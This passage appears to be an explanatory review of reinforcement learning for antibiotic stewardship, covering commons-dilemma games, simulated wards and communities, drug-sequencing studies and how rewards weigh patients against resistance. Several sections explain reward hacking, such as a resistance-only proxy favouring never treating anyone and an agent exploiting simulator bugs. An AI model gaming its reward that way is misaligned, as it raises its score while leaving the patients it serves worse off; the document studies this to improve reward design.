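# Reinforcement learning for antibiotic prescribing: how rewards weigh patients against resistance, and how they can be gamed

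## Why antibiotic prescribing is a problem of decisions over time

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to work against them. Every use of an antibiotic favours the bacteria that survive it, so a prescription that helps one patient now also makes some later infections harder to treat. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate of 4.95 million deaths associated with bacterial resistance in 2019, including 1.27 million directly attributable to it. Hospitals and health services respond with stewardship, the organised effort to use antibiotics only where they help and to prefer the drugs that promote resistance least.

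Antibiotic stewardship involves a long series of decisions whose harms appear late, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number after each one and learns to make the total as large as it can. Researchers train these agents in simulated communities and hospital wards. The number must reflect everything the designers care about, for both current and future patients, and it may fail to. The direct evidence on agents that prescribe antibiotics comes from a small set of simulation studies, and nobody has validated any of them on patients.

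### How use selects for resistance

The bacteria in a patient are rarely all alike. Most may be susceptible to a drug while a few already carry a mutation, or a gene picked up from other bacteria, that lets them survive it. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria, and the survivors multiply with less competition. According to *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse*, this selection occurs both in treated patients and in the general population.

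Resistant bacteria usually grow more slowly than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. Using the drug less can therefore, in principle, let susceptible bacteria become more common again, a point Lee and Liu take from a 2010 review by Andersson and Hughes. How fast this happens, and whether it happens at all, varies. In *abx_amr_simulator*, Lee and Blumberg (2026) let users set how fast resistance declines in the simulated community, and they plan to add cases in which prolonged use changes resistance irreversibly.

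Doctors often have to choose a drug before they know what they are treating. A laboratory typically needs several days to grow a sample and test which drugs work on it, and those days can be critical. So the doctor starts empirical treatment, based on symptoms, setting and quick tests. A correct early choice lowers mortality significantly. Uncertainty pushes doctors towards broad-spectrum drugs, which are active against many kinds of bacteria, rather than narrow-spectrum drugs, which are active against few. *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance* (Colman, Krockow and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that doctors give more weight to the danger of leaving a bacterial infection untreated than to the consequences of treating someone who has none.

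### Who benefits and who pays

Antibiotic use is usually compared to grazing on a common pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. *Do We Need to Put Society First?* (Foster and Grundmann, 2006) applies this "tragedy of the commons" to antibiotics, where the shared resource is drugs that still work. If the comparison holds, new drugs alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and *Ethics and antibiotic resistance* concludes that the response should include, and perhaps centre on, regulating how people use the drugs they have. *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons* (O'Brien, Blumberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,530 infectious disease professionals in the United States, 96% of whom believed that over-prescription could lead to such a tragedy, but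 it also notes that mathematical models had rarely produced evidence for one.

Colman and colleagues set out to supply a proof. The players in their game are doctors, each of whom cares only about the health of his or her own patients. Let φ be the probability that a patient with symptoms really has a bacterial infection, q the share of such patients in the population who currently get antibiotics, and p the probability that a given doctor prescribes. The game assumes that heavy use ruins the drugs along a straight line. When nobody uses antibiotics they prevent all serious illness from bacterial infection; when everybody does, they prevent none. The doctor's payoff is then

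π = φ[p(1 − q) − 1].

As long as some patients go without antibiotics, 1 − q is positive and the payoff rises with p, so always prescribing is a doctor's best choice whatever the other doctors do. But if all doctors behave alike, p equals q, and the payoff peaks when half of the patients get antibiotics. Under the formula, serious illness among infected patients is then 75% of its level without antibiotics, and it returns to 100% if doctors always prescribe. Every doctor would do better if all of them prescribed less, but none gains by being the first to cut back. Colman and colleagues also model how prescribing habits change over time, and find that prescribing rises towards 100% from any starting level above zero.

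This result depends heavily on the assumed straight line. When everyone is treated, patients suffer a fraction k of the illness they would suffer untreated, and the original game sets k at 1. Colman and colleagues first write that a smaller k would not drastically affect their main results, but their discussion of limitations shows that the dilemma disappears when k is below one half, because treating everyone is then best for everyone. When k is between one half and one, the dilemma remains and the best common level of treatment is 1/(2k), or 62.5% of patients if k is 0.8. The original game's optimum of treating half of patients therefore follows from its assumptions and is not a guide to a clinical target.

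The game also leaves out the benefit that a cured patient stops infecting others. It assumes that an untreated patient's risk does not depend on how many other people get treatment. *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* (Porco, Gao and colleagues, 2012) had included this benefit. In the paper's simpler model, people are uninfected, infected with a susceptible strain or infected with a resistant one, and they choose how readily to get treatment. Resistance reduces a strain's fitness by making it spread less easily. Wider treatment produces more resistant infections, but the fall in susceptible infections offsets them, and a tragedy of the commons never occurs.

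Their richer model adds a mild stage that may progress to a severe one. People choose how readily to treat the mild stage, and the aim is to spend as little time as possible severely ill. Early treatment can now backfire, because resistance that emerges during the mild stage leaves the severe stage untreatable. What follows depends on how often treatment produces resistance and on how well the resistant strain spreads:

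- If treatment seldom produces resistance but the resistant strain spreads easily, a tragedy of the commons is possible. The treated person gets most of the benefit and the community much of the harm. In one numerical example severe illness affected between 27% and 34% of the population, with more of it the more the community treated.
- If treatment often produces resistance that spreads poorly, treating mild illness can harm the patient and help the community.
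- If resistance arises often and also spreads easily, both may lose. Nobody's interests conflict here, and restraint serves the patient too.

Under other settings, more treatment helps everyone. Where resistance puts the bacteria at almost no disadvantage, the susceptible strain dies out and further treatment makes no difference to anyone.

Patients' interests therefore conflict only under some conditions, which matters to anyone designing a score that accounts for the conflict. Both analyses describe where a population settles in the long run, whereas a prescriber needs a rule for choosing a drug for the current patient, given this month's resistance. Porco and colleagues also include only one drug and assume perfect information, though they note that people actually make these decisions in real time with partial information.

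### One prescription in the terms of reinforcement learning

Lee and Blumberg's simulated community and Lee and Liu's simulated ward of 200 patients both treat prescribing as a series of decisions over time. At a clinic visit in the simulated community, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next: whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and how much resistance to each drug circulates locally. The *action* is the prescription. The *reward* is a number the agent then receives, such as a positive one for a cure or a negative one for a treatment failure. The *transition* is the random process that produces the next state from the current state and action, in which the patient recovers or does not and resistance to the drug just used rises slightly. The *policy* is the rule, learned or fixed, that maps what the agent observes to a prescription. A crude policy would be to give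 the narrow-spectrum drug whenever infection is more likely than not. These parts make up a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies each reward by this factor once for every step until the reward arrives, then maximises the expected sum. With a factor of 0.99 and one step per day, a treatment failure 100 days away keeps 37% of its weight. With 0.95, it keeps 0.6%. Even if the reward function counts all patients equally, the agent may ignore next season's resistance because discounting gives next season's patients almost no weight.

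The agent seldom sees the full state, which is called *partial observability*. In the simulated community, it receives an estimated probability of infection for each patient, but not whether the patient is actually infected. Its information on resistance may be noisy, biased or out of date, like a hospital's antibiogram, a periodically updated table of the share of local bacterial samples that resist each drug. The same problem arises in laboratory work. In *Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations*, an agent doses bacteria based on their growth rate, which does not reveal the damage inside the cells.

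Unlike the doctors in Colman and colleagues' game, an agent that prescribes for a whole community also treats the later patients. If the reward counts those patients and the discount factor gives them some weight, the conflict between one patient and the rest becomes a trade-off within a single total reward. Lee and Liu give a related reason for using reinforcement learning: if bad incentives are the root of the problem, an agent with an explicit reward can help researchers find out which incentives lead to better collective results.

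Both simulators train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent runs its current policy and records what happens. It then estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than it expected in that situation, and makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. It goes over the same records several times before collecting new ones. This can change the policy so much that performance collapses, so PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the agent collected the data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The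 limit steadies learning but does not affect whether the reward is right. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that methods of this family remain vulnerable if the objective is flawed.

### Proxies, and what it means to game one

Nobody can write "the health of all present and future patients" as a formula, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, they might use the share of bacteria that are resistant as a proxy for how treatable future infections will be. A reward is *misspecified* if the policy that maximizes it is not the policy the designers want. *Reward gaming*, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, occurs when a policy scores higher on the proxy while doing worse on the goal. The term does not imply intent, because training favors whatever raises the score,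 whether or not it serves the goal.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of true reward under a policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

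If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a policy that does better on the proxy never does worse on the true goal. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would value more. In prescribing, a reward based only on low resistance is also hackable, because it can rank a policy of never treating anyone above one that cures the sick.

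Skalse and colleagues then prove that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. If a hospital is choosing from a finite list, such as ten written protocols, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the hospital may not have found it.

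The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy may never lead to gaming in practice. It need not even be misspecified, since it may rank mediocre policies wrongly and still rank the right one first. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical test, which uses a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, for comparison. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. For antibiotics, the obvious base policy is how doctors prescribe now. An agent that improved its own score but left patients worse off than under current practice would meet the definition.

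### A wrong reward, a wrong simulator or unfinished training

An agent can prescribe badly because its simulator is wrong, even if it has not gamed its reward. If resistance fades within weeks in the simulation but lasts for years in reality, the best policy for the simulated community will overuse antibiotics in a real one, however good the reward. An agent may also exploit bugs in the software. Skalse and colleagues mention one that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke its physics simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists the exploitation of such bugs separately from the optimisation of a poor proxy.

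Training may instead have stopped before the agent found the best policy, which is common in reinforcement learning. If the reward and the simulator are both sound, longer training should improve the outcome. If the reward is wrong, longer training can make the outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. An agent trained on a bad reward may therefore look safe only because it has not yet optimised that reward far enough to reveal the problem.

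One result from the simulated ward shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Lee and Liu trained policies under three strengths of penalty for resistance. The policy with the heaviest penalty almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug, and it ended with the most resistance and the lowest cure rate. They suggest that severe infections clear slowly without an effective drug and so have longer to spread. That could explain how resistance rose, but not why training settled on such a policy when the reward penalised resistance. One check would be to score the other two policies under the heavy-penalty reward. If either earns more, training missed a better policy; otherwise, some other part of the reward, or the discounting of later days, outweighed the penalty. Lee and Liu trained only one policy at each strength, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the result,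 which they present as an observation from the model without a demonstrated mechanism.

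## How simulated patients and bacteria respond to a prescription

An agent learns from what its simulator does after each prescription, so the simulator shapes the best policy as much as the reward does. Lee and Blumberg simulate a stream of patients in a community and keep one resistance level for each drug. Lee and Liu count the bacteria inside each of 200 patients on a ward. Other researchers model only bacteria. These choices matter for stewardship because giving an antibiotic to someone without an infection raises resistance in the community simulator, does nothing to the bacteria in the ward simulator, and cannot happen in a model without patients.

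### The community simulator

At each step, the community simulator generates new patients, each with six attributes. One is the probability that the patient has a bacterial infection. Two scale the benefit and likelihood of successful treatment, and two scale the harm and likelihood of failure. The last is the chance of recovering without treatment. Users can give every patient the same values or draw them from a distribution. The simulator then randomly sets whether each patient is actually infected.

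In the experiments of a companion report, *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* (2026), the standard patient has an infection probability of 0.7. The researchers chose this value so that neither treating everyone nor treating no one would be an obvious solution. Some experiments mix high-risk patients, whose infection probability averages 0.84, with low-risk patients, whose probability averages 0.56. An agent that withholds drugs from the low-risk group therefore still leaves mostly infected people untreated. Withholding would do far less harm in a clinic where most patients have viral infections.

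The agent receives an estimate of each patient's infection probability, a reported resistance level for each drug and, in some experiments, the patient's other attributes. It then chooses one drug or none for each patient. If an infected patient gets a drug, the probability that the infection resists it is the drug's current resistance level. The treatment succeeds or fails and may cause side effects, and the agent moves on to new patients. Its reward can combine patients' outcomes with a penalty for resistance, in proportions the user sets.

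Lee and Blumberg model resistance to each drug as a "leaky balloon". Every prescription pumps in some pressure, and pressure leaks out over time. A minimal rule with this behaviour, simpler than the package's own code, is

p(t + 1) = (1 − ℓ) p(t) + n(t),

where p is the pressure, ℓ the share that leaks out in one step and n the number of prescriptions of the drug in that step. At a steady rate of n prescriptions per step, the pressure settles at n/ℓ. If 1% leaks out per step, the pressure takes 69 steps to halve after prescribing stops. The number of patients matters too: ten patients per step, as in the most demanding experiments, can pump up the balloon ten times as fast as one.

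A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts pressure into a resistance level between 0 and 1. Users set the leak and a "flatness" parameter, which controls how steeply resistance emerges. Near the top of the curve, one prescription more or fewer hardly changes resistance. An agent that has driven resistance to a drug that high may have to withhold it for many steps before it begins to work again, so the agent learns little from withholding it occasionally during training.

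Every prescription of a drug adds pressure, whether or not the patient was infected, so the simulator penalises pointless treatment in the long run. But a patient who has just taken a drug is no more likely than anyone else to have a resistant infection next time. Patients do not infect each other, and the mix of patients stays the same whatever the agent prescribes. The simulator therefore omits a benefit that Porco and colleagues included in their game, that a cured patient stops spreading the infection. Leaving an infected person untreated harms only that person in the simulator, which makes restraint look less harmful than it would be for a contagious disease.

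The simulator can also represent cross-resistance, in which using one drug raises resistance to another. It can't represent the opposite effect, although real bacteria that become resistant to one drug sometimes become more sensitive to another. The simulator also ignores which species causes an infection, whereas a hospital's antibiogram lists resistance separately for each species. The researchers suspect that this makes their results an upper bound on a policy's benefit. The simulator also leaves out contagion, and this omission could shift the results in either direction.

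In one set of experiments, the resistance readings are noisy, biased and late. The agent receives a new one only every 90 steps, with a noise setting of 0.2 and a bias of −0.2. If true resistance is 35%, the reading is 15% before noise, and it doesn't change until the next update, even if resistance doubles. In the most complex experiments, the agent also receives only two attributes of low-risk patients (the estimated infection probability and the chance of spontaneous recovery) but all attributes of high-risk patients, who would get a fuller examination in practice.

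### The ward simulator

Lee and Liu's ward is a square of 50 by 50 metres with 200 patients, none of whom arrives or leaves during the 30 simulated days. At the start 40 patients are infected. Half of these carry 100,000 susceptible and 1,000 resistant bacteria, and the other half carry the reverse. Two equations govern the susceptible bacteria S and the resistant bacteria R in each patient:

dS/dt = r_S S (1 − (S + R)/K) − μS − φS − mS

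dR/dt = r_R R (1 − (S + R)/K) − μR − αφR + mS

The first term in each equation is growth, which slows as the total number of bacteria approaches the patient's capacity K of one billion. Susceptible bacteria grow at a rate r_S of 0.60 per day and resistant ones at a rate r_R of 0.55. The difference is the fitness cost of resistance. The body clears both at a rate μ of 0.1. The drug kills susceptible bacteria at a rate φ and resistant ones at a fraction α of that rate. Mutation turns susceptible bacteria into resistant ones at a rate m of one in a million per day.

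When a patient carries far fewer than a billion bacteria, crowding hardly matters, and the resistant bacteria grow at a net daily rate of

0.55 − 0.10 − αφ = 0.45 − αφ.

Lee and Liu publish the values of α and φ for each drug. The other figures in the table follow from their equations, their default parameters and their simulator's ten update steps per day. A positive rate means growth.

| Prescription | Kill rate for resistant bacteria (αφ) | Net daily growth, susceptible | Net daily growth, resistant | 100,000 resistant bacteria after 30 days |
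|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 0 ("narrow-spectrum") | 0.330 | −1.70 | +0.12 | about 3.5 million |
| Drug 1 ("intermediate") | 0.192 | −1.90 | +0.26 | about 145 million |
| Drug 2 ("broad-spectrum"), moderate or severe case | 0.500 | −2.00 | −0.05 | about 22,000 |
| Drug 2, mild case | 0.250 | −0.75 | +0.20 | about 34 million |
| No drug (not available to the agent) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.45 | about 800 million |

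Only Drug 2 reduces the number of resistant bacteria, and only in moderate and severe cases, because Lee and Liu halve its kill rate in mild ones. The simulator counts a patient as cured once the total falls below 10,000 bacteria. A patient who starts with 100,000 resistant bacteria would need about 46 days of Drug 2 to get there, but the episode lasts 30 days. No policy can cure the 20 patients who start this way, who make up half of the initial infections.

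The decline of 0.05 per day under Drug 2 equals the fitness cost of resistance. If resistant bacteria grew as fast as susceptible ones, or if either the drug's kill rate or its residual effect were 10% lower, Drug 2 would merely hold their numbers steady. When Lee and Liu varied the two transmission parameters and the mutation rate by 20%, the mean resistant fraction at the end stayed between 46% and 50%. They did not vary the kill rates or the residual effects, which determine whether any drug can reduce resistance. They describe the defaults as heuristic starting points, not calibrated to any hospital or pathogen.

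#### What Drug 2 cannot do in this ward

The model has only one kind of resistance. A resistant bacterium survives all three drugs to a degree that nothing it encounters can change, so using Drug 2 cannot produce bacteria that resist Drug 2 in particular. Doctors usually hold back a broad-spectrum drug so that it will still work for patients who need it later. This reason does not apply in the simulated ward, where the broad-spectrum drug works as well on the last day as on the first. The spectrum labels are also loose, because the model does not track which species a drug covers.

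Prescribing also creates almost no new resistance. Every drug makes the susceptible bacteria decline, so a patient who starts with 100,000 of them gains at most about 0.1 resistant bacteria per day through mutation, while patients in the susceptible group already carry 1,000 resistant bacteria. Prescriptions affect resistance in the ward by favouring or suppressing the resistant bacteria already present at the start, and by changing how those bacteria spread.

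At these rates, resistant bacteria multiply under the two drugs other than Drug 2. This supports Lee and Liu's suggested explanation for why the policy that nearly stopped using Drug 2 under a heavy resistance penalty ended with the most resistance.

#### How resistance spreads

Resistant bacteria reach other patients by contact and through contaminated surfaces. For two patients less than two metres apart, the probability of transmission by contact is

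P = 1 − exp(−0.15 ρ),

where ρ is the resistant fraction of the source patient, meaning resistant bacteria divided by all bacteria. This gives 14% if all the source's bacteria are resistant, 7% if half are and zero if none are. The total number of bacteria does not enter the formula. A drug that kills only susceptible bacteria raises ρ, so it makes the patient more contagious by contact even as the infection shrinks. If patients were spread evenly over the ward, each would have about one neighbour within range.

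A successful contact adds 10,000 bacteria to the recipient, in the same proportions as in the source. Surface contamination, unlike the amount transferred by contact, increases with the number of resistant bacteria a patient carries. Infected patients shed 0.01% of their resistant bacteria around them each day, mostly within a few metres, and the simulator clears the surfaces before the next day. A patient who picks up bacteria from a surface gains 1,000 resistant ones.

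The simulator updates the bacteria only in patients who carry more than 10,000. If a previously uninfected patient picks up 1,000 resistant bacteria from a surface, the number therefore stays at 1,000 until the next transmission, whatever is prescribed. This patient's resistant fraction is 100%, the same as if they carried a hundred million resistant bacteria, and it adds half a percentage point to the average resistant fraction over 200 patients.

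The resistant fraction can also rise in patients whom the agent treats successfully. According to the equations, a patient who starts with 100,000 susceptible and 1,000 resistant bacteria and gets Drug 0 has about 3,700 bacteria left after two days and counts as cured. But the resistant fraction has risen from 1% to 35%, where it stays unless new bacteria arrive. Without a drug, the infection would have grown towards the patient's capacity while the resistant fraction stayed below 1%, so the untreated patient would look better by that fraction alone.

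The simulator also has rules for removing patients, either as recovered below 1,000 bacteria or as treatment failures at 900 million. Lee and Liu note that neither happened in any recorded episode, and their equations rule out both. Without treatment, growth and natural clearance balance at about 833 million bacteria, below the failure threshold. The strongest drug cuts susceptible bacteria by a factor of about nine in a day, so a patient who begins the day just above 10,000 ends it above 1,000, and the simulator then stops updating the count. Because no patient is ever removed, the agent learns about harm to patients only through bacterial counts and the terms its designers put into the reward.

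#### What the agent sees and the option it lacks

Each day the agent receives twelve numbers for each patient. They include the patient's position, the severity of the infection, the day, the previous drug, the total bacterial load and its change since the day before. Two others are the average resistant fraction on the ward and a delayed, noisy estimate of how many resistant bacteria are nearby. Lee and Liu keep three more as placeholders for other illnesses, but these have no effect.

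The agent does not observe the patient's own resistant fraction, but it can often infer it from the response to treatment. After one day of Drug 0, the bacterial load falls to about a sixth of its previous level if the infection was mostly susceptible, and rises by about 12% if it was mostly resistant. A doctor waiting for laboratory results rarely gets such a clear signal in one day.

The agent must then give each of the 200 patients one of the three drugs, even those with no infection. Lee and Liu acknowledge that the agent resembles a system of proactive surveillance and intervention more than a doctor who responds to diagnosed infections. The simulation leaves out a central part of stewardship, deciding who needs no antibiotic. It also leaves out the main benefit of using antibiotics less, because the fitness cost lets susceptible bacteria regain ground only when no drug is present, and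 infected patients in this ward are always on a drug.

Adding a "no drug" action would not fix this by itself. Without treatment, even a mild infection grows by more than half each day because the model's natural clearance is too weak to end it. For patients below the 10,000 threshold, treatment makes no biological difference. Withholding drugs would therefore always harm infected patients, and its only benefit for the others would be to save money. To test whether an agent learns restraint, the simulator would also need infections that clear without treatment and some biological harm from unnecessary drugs. The community simulator has simple versions of both.

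### Bacteria that evolve under changing drugs

Unlike the ward simulator, models at the level of bacteria include resistance that differs from drug to drug and depends on which drugs came before. Many describe evolution as a walk across a *fitness landscape*, which assigns each genotype (genetic variant) a growth rate under a given drug. Under strong selection, a population moves from one genotype to a neighbouring one that grows better. In *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy*, Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues (2015) wrote these moves as a table of probabilities for each drug and used it to study how the order of drugs affects evolution. A genotype that grows well under one drug may grow poorly under the next, so a good sequence can lead bacteria to genotypes that grow poorly.

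Weaver, King and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning informs optimal treatment strategies to limit antibiotic resistance*, trained agents to find such sequences for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They used laboratory measurements of a gene that helps the bacterium resist beta-lactams, the antibiotic family that includes penicillin. Weaver, Maltas and Scott (2023) describe the set-up in an earlier version of the paper. Each of four places in the gene can be mutated or not, giving 16 genotypes. The agent chooses one of 15 drugs on each of 20 simulated days, and the population may then mutate to a neighbouring genotype. The reward is 1 − f, where f is the population's fitness under the chosen drug, so slower growth earns a higher reward.

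The researchers trained 100 agents that saw the genotype, which a clinic would rarely know, and 100 that saw only the current fitness and the previous drug. Each agent trained for 500 episodes using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. All 100 agents that saw the genotype beat random drug choice and every two-drug cycle, and some came close to the best possible policy, which the researchers could calculate exactly. Of the agents that did not see the genotype, 98 beat random choice, and on average they also beat every two-drug cycle.

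The best policy used one drug, cefotaxime, in more than half of all steps. More than half of the 16 genotypes grow poorly under it, so the other drugs can often push the population into a state that cefotaxime controls. The three agents with the smallest gains over random choice never used cefotaxime.

Weaver and colleagues also added random errors to the fitness readings. In one test the errors had a variance of 2, so a typical error was about as large as the fitness values. Average fitness was 1.41 under the learned policies, compared with 1.88 under random choice. In the 2024 paper, they also report that agents learned useful policies from delayed measurements and that the method extended to landscapes of up to 1,024 genotypes. These tests show that an agent can steer evolution using noisy or delayed measurements, but not that it could do so in a patient, where drug concentrations rise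 and fall with each dose. Medical Economics (2025) reported that Eshan King, Jacob Scott and colleagues have since built models that include these changes, because traditional models assume a constant drug level.

#### Using a weak drug to prepare for a strong one

Maltas and Wood (2019), in *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies*, studied *Enterococcus faecalis*, another gut bacterium that can cause serious infections. They exposed four populations to each of 15 antibiotics for eight days, then tested one resistant mutant from each of the 60 populations against all 15 drugs. In 73% of cases, resistance to the drug used for selection came with a measurable change in the response to another drug. Sometimes this was cross-resistance and sometimes *collateral sensitivity*, in which resistance to one drug makes bacteria more vulnerable to another. The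 pattern varied even among populations that had evolved under the same drug.

Maltas and Wood then built a Markov decision process from these measurements, using six of the drugs. Its state is the level of resistance to each drug on a scale of 11 steps, which allows about 1.8 million combinations. The action is the next drug. To find the next state, the model adds one of that drug's four measured patterns, chosen at random, to the current levels. Using daptomycin, for example, always raises resistance to daptomycin, while resistance to ampicillin rises with probability 1/4, falls with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays the same. The reward is minus the resistance to the drug in use. They computed the best policies directly, without training an agent.

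With a discount factor of 0, the policy always picks the drug that works best now, and resistance eventually climbs almost to its maximum. With a factor of 0.99, the policy is far-sighted and keeps average resistance low indefinitely. It usually applies a drug to which the bacteria have the lowest possible resistance, rather than one that works moderately well, but occasionally it chooses a drug that hardly works at all because that drug leaves the bacteria vulnerable to the next. When Maltas and Wood removed this collateral sensitivity from the data, resistance rose quickly to its maximum even under the far-sighted policy.

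A laboratory experiment supported the idea. Maltas and Wood measured new patterns for four drugs and took two sequences of drugs from the model. Over 20 days, they used 60 bacterial populations to compare these sequences with single drugs, all six two-drug cycles, one four-drug cycle and growth without drugs. Bacteria grew least overall under the model's sequences. The sequences were fixed in advance and did not respond to measured resistance, but simulations suggested this would reduce their effectiveness only slightly over so short a time. But the experiment tested only one of the 24 possible orders for the four-drug cycle, and Maltas and Wood acknowledge that another order could have done as well as the model's sequences.

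#### Choosing the dose

In some studies, the agent decides how much drug to apply to a single population of cells. *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (Engelhardt, 2019) was an early example using deep reinforcement learning. It addresses the risk that a rare event, such as the appearance of one resistant mutant, can have disastrous effects on how the whole population evolves. A dosing schedule that works on average may fail badly after such an event, so the agent has to learn to respond as the population changes.

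Cells can also survive a drug without mutating, by switching temporarily to a less vulnerable state. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Non-Markovian Cellular Population Dynamics* (2024) models cells that switch between a susceptible and a resistant state. Their response depends on the history of drug exposure, which a standard Markov decision process does not allow for. The reward is minus the growth rate of the whole population, which encourages the agent to wipe it out. According to a summary by the physics and AI institute IAIFI (2026), the learned policy controlled the cells better than constant dosing, better than the best schedule for cells without memory, and better than pulses timed by the fraction of resistant cells.

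*Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations*, the laboratory-oriented paper, also uses deep Q-learning. It uses feedback because constant dosing gave unreliable results in its model. Bacteria with the same genes may differ in hidden damage and in how they divide their resources among proteins. The agent learns over repeated trials and needs no equations for what happens inside the cells. That makes the method easier to apply to systems that nobody can model precisely, but each new system requires new trials.

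### What a reward without patients leaves out

Most of these models use slower bacterial growth as the measure of better treatment. That may be the actual goal for a flask of bacteria, but it is only a proxy for helping a patient. Every simulated population is a bacterial infection, so an agent never encounters a patient who probably has a virus and therefore would not benefit from an antibiotic. In Weaver and colleagues' reward, 1 − f also includes no penalty for side effects, so an agent would learn to avoid a toxic drug only if that drug also controlled the bacteria poorly.

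Averages also hide when harm occurs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one schedule keeps bacterial fitness at 0.4 for 20 days, while another keeps it at 0.2 for 19 days and lets it jump to 3 on the remaining day. The average is 0.40 for the first and 0.34 for the second. Because the reward adds up daily growth, the second schedule earns a higher reward if there is no discounting. But if the day of high fitness came early in a bloodstream infection, the patient might not survive.

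Maltas and Wood's far-sighted policy raises this problem because it achieves its low average resistance by occasionally applying an ineffective drug. They say that their bacteria have no host and that they did not design the sequences for the clinic. Each step in their original data represents eight days of evolution. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy still gives considerable weight to resistance 100 steps away, which is more than two years later. Few patients take antibiotics for that long. If a hospital applied such a policy, the patient who received the weak drug would usually not be among those who benefited from the bacteria's new vulnerability. The reward has no term for individual patients, so it does not measure whether one patient received worse treatment for another's benefit.

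Even with a more detailed model of the patient, researchers still have to decide how much each harm should count. *Optimal Multi-Drug Therapies for Antimicrobial Resistance with Horizontal Transfer* adds an immune system and the transfer of resistance genes between bacteria, and it uses mathematical optimisation to find the best treatment. The calculations produced schedules that alternate between antibiotics, but the best schedule depended on the initial state of the infection and on the weight the researchers gave each harm.

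## How a reward weighs one patient against future patients

Designers can penalize a prescribing agent for resistance in two ways. They can keep scoring patients long enough that the agent loses reward when drugs begin to fail, or they can subtract reward directly as soon as resistance rises. In the community simulator, designers can combine the two in any proportion by setting a single number.

### The community simulator's formula

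At each step, Lee and Blumberg calculate the reward as

R = (1 − λ) × R_individual + λ × R_community,

where the resistance weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The individual part is the average net clinical benefit: credit for successful treatments, less deductions for failures and side effects. The community part falls as resistance to the drugs rises. With λ at 1, only resistance counts and the best policy is never to prescribe. With λ at 0, only patients' outcomes count, which is the setting in all the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship*.

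The simulator bases the individual part of the reward on what happened to the patients, including infections the agent could not see, but it bases the community part on reported resistance. Readings that are always too low by the same amount reduce every policy's penalty equally and don't change which policy is best, unless readings can't go below zero. In that case, if readings were 20 percentage points too low, any resistance below 20% would add no penalty. Delayed readings do more harm, because the penalty may not change until long after the prescriptions that raised resistance.

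Whether a λ of 0.5 weighs today's patients and the community equally depends on the units used for each. Suppose a cure adds 1 and the community part is minus the resistance level, written as a fraction. At λ = 0.5, a rise of ten percentage points in resistance then lowers the reward in one step as much as losing one cure for every ten patients. If the designer writes resistance as a percentage instead, a rise of one point lowers the reward as much as losing one cure for every patient, and λ would have to fall to about 0.01 to restore the original policy. If the community part is an average over drugs, adding a second drug that nobody uses also halves the weight on resistance to the first.

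The relative weight on resistance is proportional to λ/(1 − λ), so equal increases in λ do not raise it equally. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the weight by half, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles it. Units also matter in Lee and Liu's ward simulator, which puts efficacy, resistance, cost and adverse effects on one scale.

### A town with one drug

An invented example shows what the weight does to prescribing. A town has one antibiotic. Of its patients, 70% have a bacterial infection, the prescriber cannot tell which ones, and a share x of all patients gets the drug. Resistance settles at the same level x, so if a quarter of patients get the drug, a quarter of infections resist it. A success earns 1 and a failed treatment costs 1. Everything else scores zero, including an infection left untreated. The average benefit per patient is

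B(x) = 0.7x[(1 − x) − x] = 0.7x(1 − 2x).

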